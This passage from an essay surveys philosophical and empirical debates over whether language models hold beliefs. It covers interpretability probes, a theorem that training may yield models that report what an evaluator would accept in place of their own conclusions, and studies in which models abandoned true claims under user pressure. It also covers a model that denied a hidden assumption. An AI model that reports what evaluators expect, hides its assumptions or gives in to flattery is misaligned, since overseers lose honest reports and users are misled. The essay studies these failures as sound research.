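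To test whether stability predicts behavior, the researchers paired beliefs of nearly equal strength but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, challenged its answer three times, and averaged the size of the change in the original answer's probability after each challenge. For example, if the probability went from 0.90 to 0.80, then to 0.85 and stayed there, the average change would be (0.10 + 0.05 + 0)/3 = 0.05.

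The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. But the typical difference was only 0.01 to 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations. The measure also counts increases in confidence as movement, so it does not show how often a model gave in. The results are only indirect evidence that the models use these internal states, because the researchers never altered the states to see whether the behavior changed. The researchers also warn against treating stability as a goal, since a false belief that survives every correction is very stable.

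### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that readings of a model's internal activity are too fragile to establish beliefs unless researchers tie them to behavior across many situations. One of their reasons is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer, for instance, may accept a client's innocence in court without believing in it. Acceptance varies with the practical situation, whereas belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts.

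An accepted statement can satisfy all four conditions to some degree. It influences what the model writes, can concern any subject, and must fit with the other statements the model accepts. A probe trained on labels of "true" and "false" is too crude to distinguish accepting a statement from believing it.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked Gemma what a pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The bird perched on the limb and it sang". When they instructed it to prefer nonsensical interpretations, the sensible answer lost almost all its dominance in the model's internal activity. The instruction is no evidence that the limb sang, so an internal state that changes because of it behaves more like acceptance than belief.

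Friedman and Duede also point out that a believer may be fragmented, with different beliefs active in different contexts, and that a probe applied in one context would miss this. They draw a comparison with neuroscience, where a 2017 paper by John Krakauer and colleagues argued that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Researchers had to watch electric fish catch prey to learn which electrical signals to apply, and only then discovered how the fish filter them.

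Defenders of probes can answer part of the objection by pointing out that the use condition ties an internal state to behavior. But a single successful intervention doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance either. A better reply is to include probes in behavioral experiments. Researchers could change the evidence for a statement in some conversations and only the consequences of being wrong in others, and record the probe's value in both. If the value changes with the evidence but not with the consequences, it behaves like a belief. Smolin and Wilder's screening decisions already vary the consequences in this way.

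Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioral evidence has weaknesses too, since a model may act differently when it detects an observer, and its internal activity may then reveal what its behavior does not. They do not want to abandon work on internal states, but they deny that it is even the largest part of what we need.

### The impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge

Beliefs are hard to identify from outside, and one alternative is to train a model to report them honestly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that an important class of training methods cannot guarantee honest reports. They represent an agent's beliefs as a probabilistic model of its environment. An answer is honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. During training, an evaluator rewards the answers it thinks are correct.

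For example, suppose an evaluator judges whether numbers are prime by dividing them by the first ten primes, up to 29. In training, all the numbers lie between 30 and 960. Every composite number in that range has a prime factor of at most 29, so the evaluator never makes a mistake. Two agents would receive full marks:

- An honest agent works out whether the number is prime and reports the result.
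- An evaluation simulator works out what the evaluator would conclude and reports that.

Later, somebody asks whether o3-mini's number, 6,340,427, is prime. None of the first ten primes divides it, so the evaluator would call it prime. The simulator therefore answers "prime", even if it has found the factors, while the honest agent answers "composite". No reward in training could have distinguished the two, because they had always given the same answers.

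Friedl and colleagues prove the general result. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor one equally capable agent over another may produce the simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under that training objective in all circumstances is a simulator. The second case would arise in the example if training included numbers like 6,340,427.

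The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The feedback depends only on what the agent does, not on its internal states.
- The training method does not favor one fully capable agent over another.
- The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question refers clearly to one of them.
- The evaluator would make mistakes in at least some circumstances outside training.

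Developers could try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by making its second assumption false. Friedl and colleagues show that training may produce a model that simulates an evaluator, so honesty isn't certain, but they don't estimate how likely this is. Actual training methods may favor honesty if simulating an evaluator is harder for a model to learn than reporting its own conclusion.

The first assumption allows the use of probes. The authors suggest, as future work, using methods that examine internal states to provide feedback. A developer could then reward an agent for giving the answer that matches its internal belief, even when nobody else knows the correct answer.

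This would work only if the probe had found the belief, and what it has found is similarly ambiguous. People train probes on statements they can label, and for those statements "true" and "what the evaluator would call true" may coincide completely. A probe trained on numbers below 961 could detect either. Its accuracy cannot show which one it detects, and coherence may not help, since an evaluator's opinions can also be coherent. Changing the detected state might help, if researchers can find a task where the two lead to different choices. Suppose an agent needs a prime for a calculation and no evaluator will see the result. If the agent avoids 6,340,427, but changing the state the probe detects makes the agent use that number, the state is more likely to be the agent's own belief than its prediction of the evaluator's.

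## The dispute over whether language models have beliefs

Even a probe that perfectly distinguished a model's own conclusions from its predictions about an evaluator would not convince everyone that the model has beliefs. Some philosophers think that a belief is an internal state, which a probe might find. Others think that whether a system has a belief depends only on how it behaves or would behave.

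### Three theories of belief

According to representationalism, to believe that the key is in the drawer is to have an internal state that represents the key as being there and plays the right role in producing behavior. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that such states must be capable of being true or false, must have effects, and must fit most common-sense generalizations about beliefs and desires. For example, someone who wants the key and believes it is in the drawer tends to open the drawer.

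Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies. Someone who believes that the key is in the drawer is disposed to look there when they want it, to say so when asked, and to infer that it is not in the car. Narrow versions of the theory count only behavior and inference, while wide versions also count conscious experience, such as surprise at finding the drawer empty.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs if its behavior makes good sense when we treat it as a rational agent. To avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, Dennett requires that treating the system as a rational agent explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does.

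Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply these theories to the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character combines a language model with a "memory stream", a file that records in English what the character has observed and what it wants. One character wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, so it invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat a sentence in the memory stream as a belief, much as the stored-sentence definition does. The sentence can be true or false, and it affects what the character does. Someone who had never seen the file would also find it hard to explain the character's conversations without mentioning the party. They conclude that the characters have beliefs on nearly all these theories, though on a wide dispositionalist view they may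 be only borderline believers if they lack conscious experience. The question matters to them because, on some theories of wellbeing, a system's life goes well if it gets what it desires.

### Representation in language models

A chatbot without a memory stream is a harder case, because nobody can point to the sentences it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue roughly as follows:

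1. Nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act.
2. The main theories of representation set five conditions between them.
3. Language models have internal states that meet all five.
4. Language models therefore represent the world.
5. To have beliefs, they must also behave stably enough for goals and beliefs to be the best explanation of what they do.
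6. The evidence that they do so is suggestive but not decisive.
7. It therefore remains an open question whether they have beliefs.

Some of the evidence for step 3 comes from Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never gave it the rules or described the board.

| Condition on a representation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | Probes read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations, with an error rate of 1.7% |
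| It affects what the system does | When researchers changed the internal state for a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly |
| It takes part in something like ordinary reasoning | A model learning clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, went from memorizing answers to using a general method |
| Its structure mirrors what it represents | After seeing numerical codes for shades of red, GPT-3 could match codes to shades of blue |
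| A selection process produced it | Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, much as natural selection favors useful traits |

The second row matters because a probe might learn the rules of Othello and compute the board state from a record of the moves, even if the model did not represent the board.

But Othello is a small world with exact rules, and Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that Othello-GPT shows a grasp of physical causes. They also cite evidence that it relies on thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles, and that models that handle "A is B" may fail with "B is A". They allow that systems can meet some of these conditions to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little.

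A novelist can represent a murder in detail without believing that it happened, so representing something is not enough for believing it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a further requirement, that a model somehow tag sentences as true or false and use the tags to decide what to write. They do not fully answer whether models do this, and experiments on truth probes have had mixed results that do not settle the question.

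### Dispositions to act

An obvious objection to step 5 is that a chatbot can only write. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. Besides, some language models now control robots, and others work as coding agents. A coding agent divides a task into parts, writes and tests a program, and changes its plan when a test fails. It seems natural to explain this behavior by saying the agent believed the program would work and then found out that it did not.

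They give three reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goal, the agent usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its behavior reflects a mix of influences from training and instructions. The first two seem less serious, because an employee following someone else's instructions still has beliefs about the work, and a person with amnesia still has beliefs. But if small changes in wording change what the agent appears to want, there may be no single set of goals and beliefs that explains its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs.

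They think representationalists will find the question easier to settle than interpretationists will, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model. Interpretationists have to rely on behavior, and they have much less of it to study in language models than in people.

### Predicting text and finding things out

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Some readers took this to mean that a system built to predict text cannot have beliefs.

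That argument is weak. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, compare it to inferring from "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" that he is just a basketball player. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. The reduction also has no obvious stopping point. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) notes that a stricter skeptic could deny that models even predict words and call them number crunchers. Any reason to describe models as predicting words rather than crunching numbers may also be a reason to describe what they have learned about those words.

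Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, also rejects the simple argument. He is concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks its original use is for situations in which someone finds something out and then acts or speaks differently. If you ask a friend whether a pot is full of water, the friend can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't, however well it talks. Shanahan therefore thinks we may speak loosely of its beliefs, but not in the full sense of the word.

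The strength of this argument depends on the system. Shanahan describes a progression from the bare model to a chatbot, then to systems that also take in images, use tools such as a web browser or Python, and finally control a robot. With each step, he sees less need for caution in speaking of belief. With a factoring program to run, o3-mini could have corrected its claim that 6,340,427 was prime, and even that would be a modest case of finding something out.

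The argument's standard may also be too strict for a chatbot. Someone confined to bed in another room can believe that the pot is empty because a visitor said so, and a user can tell a chatbot the same thing, though the person in bed, unlike the chatbot, has looked into other pots. In reply to a related objection, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a text-only system could form hypotheses about the world that produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that direct evidence of models forming explicit hypotheses is limited.

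### Whether a model's states answer to the truth

Another argument starts from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. A student who believes that 91 is prime has made a mistake, even if nobody notices, because 91 is 7 × 13. But if a model has learned from students' homework to predict "91 is prime" where a student would write it, its internal states are working as training selected them to.

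The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman distinguishes three kinds of view about such a standard, or norm. Some philosophers deny that belief has one, others accept one only as a trivial or purely conceptual matter, and a third group gives it real force. She argues that on either of the last two views, the way language models are built makes them incapable of having beliefs.

One reply is that developers also train chatbots on human preferences, not only to predict text. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that this further training selects internal states partly for their contribution to factually accurate answers. A state that leads the model to tell a user that 91 is prime would then fail at its function. Hofweber and colleagues defend a similar view about when a model's credences ought to be coherent. The argument from norms is therefore strongest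 against models trained only to predict text. To apply it to chatbots, its defenders need to explain why a standard that comes from training is the wrong kind. Cappelen and Dever go further, claiming that ChatGPT itself aims at truth.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues for a different norm, that you believe something only if you are obliged to change your mind when you get strong evidence against it. She adds that you can only be obliged to do what you are able to do. A language model might seem unable to change its mind, because its weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein, who discuss the argument, reply that a model can learn from the text in its context window. If a user provides a reliable correction, the model can use it for the rest of the conversation.

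A drawback of this reply is that it applies to the temporary states that arise while a model processes a conversation, but not to whatever the weights store permanently. On Helton's view, a model might therefore have beliefs during a conversation but none between conversations, whereas people keep their beliefs while they sleep.

### Many authors and no single view

A language model is trained on text by many authors who disagree, so one might expect it to contain their points of view but none of its own, and to produce whichever one the prompt suggests. This would explain the instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein.

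They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent. An instance playing chess with you today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another instance wrote yesterday, but its behavior still makes sense in terms of its own beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment gives this reply some support, though it also found that instances of one model have much in common.

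The other reply is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. Its inconsistent answers would then be evidence of lying, not of a lack of beliefs. To test this explanation, researchers would need evidence of the model's beliefs that doesn't come from its answers. Otherwise, a defender of this reply could explain away any contradiction as a lie.

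### Basic commitments under pressure

If each conversation is a separate agent, that agent should at least keep its most basic beliefs until the conversation ends. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models do this. They call a belief core if giving it up would require revising many other beliefs. Someone with such a belief should keep it even when they cannot answer an argument against it.

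The researchers chose five false claims: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 5. Each model first rejected the claim. The researchers then tried to make it accept something that conflicted with its answer, without offering any evidence about the claim itself. They used four kinds of pressure:

- Epistemic: the model has only its training data and no way to check it, so it does not really know.
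- Relational: friends or partners trust each other, so the model should trust the user.
- Concession exploitation: the model has already admitted some uncertainty and must now apply that admission to the claim.
- Meta-argumentative: the user describes the model's habits of argument, such as making a concession and then changing the subject, instead of answering its points.

A model capitulated if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment. Merely sounding less certain did not count. The researchers ran up to five fresh conversations for each model and claim, and counted the model as capitulating on that claim if it did so in any of them.

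Every model gave in. The eight models from October 2025, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, typically did so within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough to make all of them give in. Some of the eight from February 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted that pressure and identified the contradictions the user was trying to create, but gave in after longer arguments about whether a system trained on text can know anything. No model kept its belief while admitting that it could not answer the argument.

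Sokol and colleagues conclude that these commitments were not core beliefs under the conditions they tested. They do not claim that the models have no core beliefs, or no beliefs at all. Their results do not show how often models give in, or how often the models endorsed a falsehood instead of suspending judgment. The researchers did not test people with the same script. They also did not compare the five commitments with less important ones, so a model that failed their test might still defend "2 + 2 = 4" far better than the date of a minor battle.

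It is also unclear whether the models changed their beliefs or only pretended to. One prompt told the model to state the falsehood plainly, without caveats, as "our shared ground". DeepSeek Reasoner wrote "There is nothing left to hide behind" before declaring the Earth flat, which sounds theatrical. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that models explicitly presented as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out models pretending without saying so. GPT-4o went on to describe a flat world where the horizon is an edge, but a novelist could write the same description without believing it.

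A researcher could learn more by giving the model a practical task later in the conversation, such as estimating how much fuel an airliner needs to fly from Sydney to Santiago. The distance is about 11,300 kilometers on a globe but more than 25,000 on the usual flat-Earth map, which has the North Pole at its center. If the model used the shorter distance, it would still be treating the Earth as round.

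### The whole-hog argument

Cappelen and Dever deny that failures like these show that language models lack minds. Children give irrelevant answers and invent things, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans are mindless because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

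Their own position, as *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes it, is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans. The argument has three steps:

1. We observe that ChatGPT does things such as understanding and answering questions.
2. Such acts come as part of a network of mental states. To answer a question, for example, one needs beliefs about the subject and an intention to reply.
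3. ChatGPT therefore has beliefs, intentions and the rest of the network.

Cappelen and Dever do not start from a theory of belief, and they stress that they are not functionalists. They also argue that research on a model's internal mechanisms cannot help us discover its mental states, and on this they disagree with Goldstein and Levinstein.

Critics can object that "ChatGPT answered my question" is only a convenient way of speaking. Shanahan notes that people say similar things about watches and mail servers, and that this is harmless because nobody asks a watch to get the time right next time. But people do ask ChatGPT to do better next time, and sometimes it does, so the comparison with a watch does not settle whether ChatGPT literally answers questions. The second step is more doubtful, because a program that looks up train times also answers questions in an ordinary sense, and few people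 would infer that it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever need to show that ChatGPT answers questions in a richer sense, and it is hard to see how they could without relying on the wider patterns of behavior that dispositionalists and interpretationists study.

Everyday observation helps least when we suspect a model of lying, because we can observe its statements but not whether it believes them.

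### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, proposes a middle course. He is a wide dispositionalist, and compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert tends to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever kind of brain produces those tendencies. To defend this view, he imagines that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and that Jordan has all the same tendencies but a different internal architecture, so we say that Jordan "schmelieves" it. He argues that we would soon want a word for what they share, and that it would be more useful than "believes" or "schmelieves".

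Because Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the relevant tendencies, he thinks a machine without it could be at most an in-between case of a believer. He expects no agreement on which machines are conscious, so he introduces belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if:

- it consistently says so when someone asks;
- it often says so, or something consistent with it, when this is relevant to another question;
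- it rarely denies it or its obvious consequences, or claims not to know;
- it usually draws obvious conclusions from it when they matter to what it is writing;
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt. He judged that models of that time had no belief* on many such matters, but came close enough to having one on common knowledge such as the capital of France. The conditions for belief* are deliberately vague, and he recommends attributing it whenever doing so is accurate enough for the purpose. For someone planning a flight, a model that calls the Earth flat only after a long philosophical interrogation may still count as believing* that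 it is round.

Belief* is harder to apply to a model that hides something. Cooney and colleagues' model assumed that users were women, and translated accordingly, but denied this when asked. The model fails the first condition and meets the second. Schwitzgebel's account of human belief allows for such cases, as when someone finds a friend's new dungarees hideous but politely says nothing. If we treat the model's training to deny the assumption as interfering in the way politeness does, we can say that the model believes* the user is a woman and lies about it. But we then have to decide which of the model's tendencies count as interference.

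Schwitzgebel thinks such talk about robots will be practically unavoidable. If someone secretly moves the pills that a nursing robot put in a drawer, and the robot later goes to that drawer, people will say it believes the pills are there. He expects them eventually to drop the asterisk, which will change the meaning of the word "belief".

### Schwitzgebel and Posłajko on whether beliefs are real

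Krzysztof Posłajko, a philosopher who defends antirealism about belief, agrees with Schwitzgebel that statements about beliefs can be true and useful. They disagree about what people ordinarily mean by "belief". Posłajko thinks people take a belief to be a stored internal state that causes behavior. In his view, if such states don't form a natural kind, people are mistaken about what sort of thing a belief is, and the concept needs revision. Schwitzgebel thinks a belief is a pattern of tendencies and is real wherever that pattern exists.

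Posłajko cites as evidence that people explain actions by saying that someone acted "because" of a belief. Schwitzgebel replies that a glass can break because it is fragile, although fragility is only a tendency to break. He now suspects that the everyday concept of belief includes both the idea of a cause and the idea of a tendency. The two men therefore differ mainly in that Schwitzgebel respects everyday categories more and gives importance to consciousness. Posłajko hardly discusses machines, but Schwitzgebel argues that Posłajko should welcome belief*, since for an antirealist no deep fact about belief prevents us from extending the word.

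### Which definitions each position could accept

None of these positions requires just one of the three definitions of belief: a stored sentence, a provable sentence or a degree of confidence.

| Position | Stored | Provable within a limit | Degree of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | Yes, if the sentence has the right role | Only once the system has represented the conclusion | Yes, if an internal state carries the degree |
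| Dispositionalism and belief* | Only if storing the sentence produces the right tendencies | Yes, for conclusions the system readily draws | Yes, as a tendency to bet or take risks |
| Interpretationism | Only if it helps make sense of behavior | Yes, if the system acts as though it had drawn the conclusion | Yes, if the degrees predict choices |
| Shanahan's view | In a system that can check and correct the sentence | In a system that can check its premises | In a system that can gather evidence |
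| Argument from norms | If a false entry counts as a mistake | If a false conclusion counts as a mistake | If inaccuracy counts as a fault |
| Cappelen and Dever's view | Possible but not required | Possible but not required | Possible but not required |

The theories differ most over statements that a system can prove but has not yet proved. Before a prover with a limit of 24 divisions starts work on 8,191, it may contain nothing that represents the number as prime, so a representationalist should say that it does not yet believe that 8,191 is prime. A dispositionalist can say that it already believes this if it would give the answer promptly when asked.

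Schwitzgebel's in-between cases differ from degrees of confidence. If a model says "certainly" whenever it answers a question but gives different answers on different days, it only partly has a belief*. A model that consistently gives rain a probability of 0.6 and plans accordingly fully believes* that rain is 60% likely.
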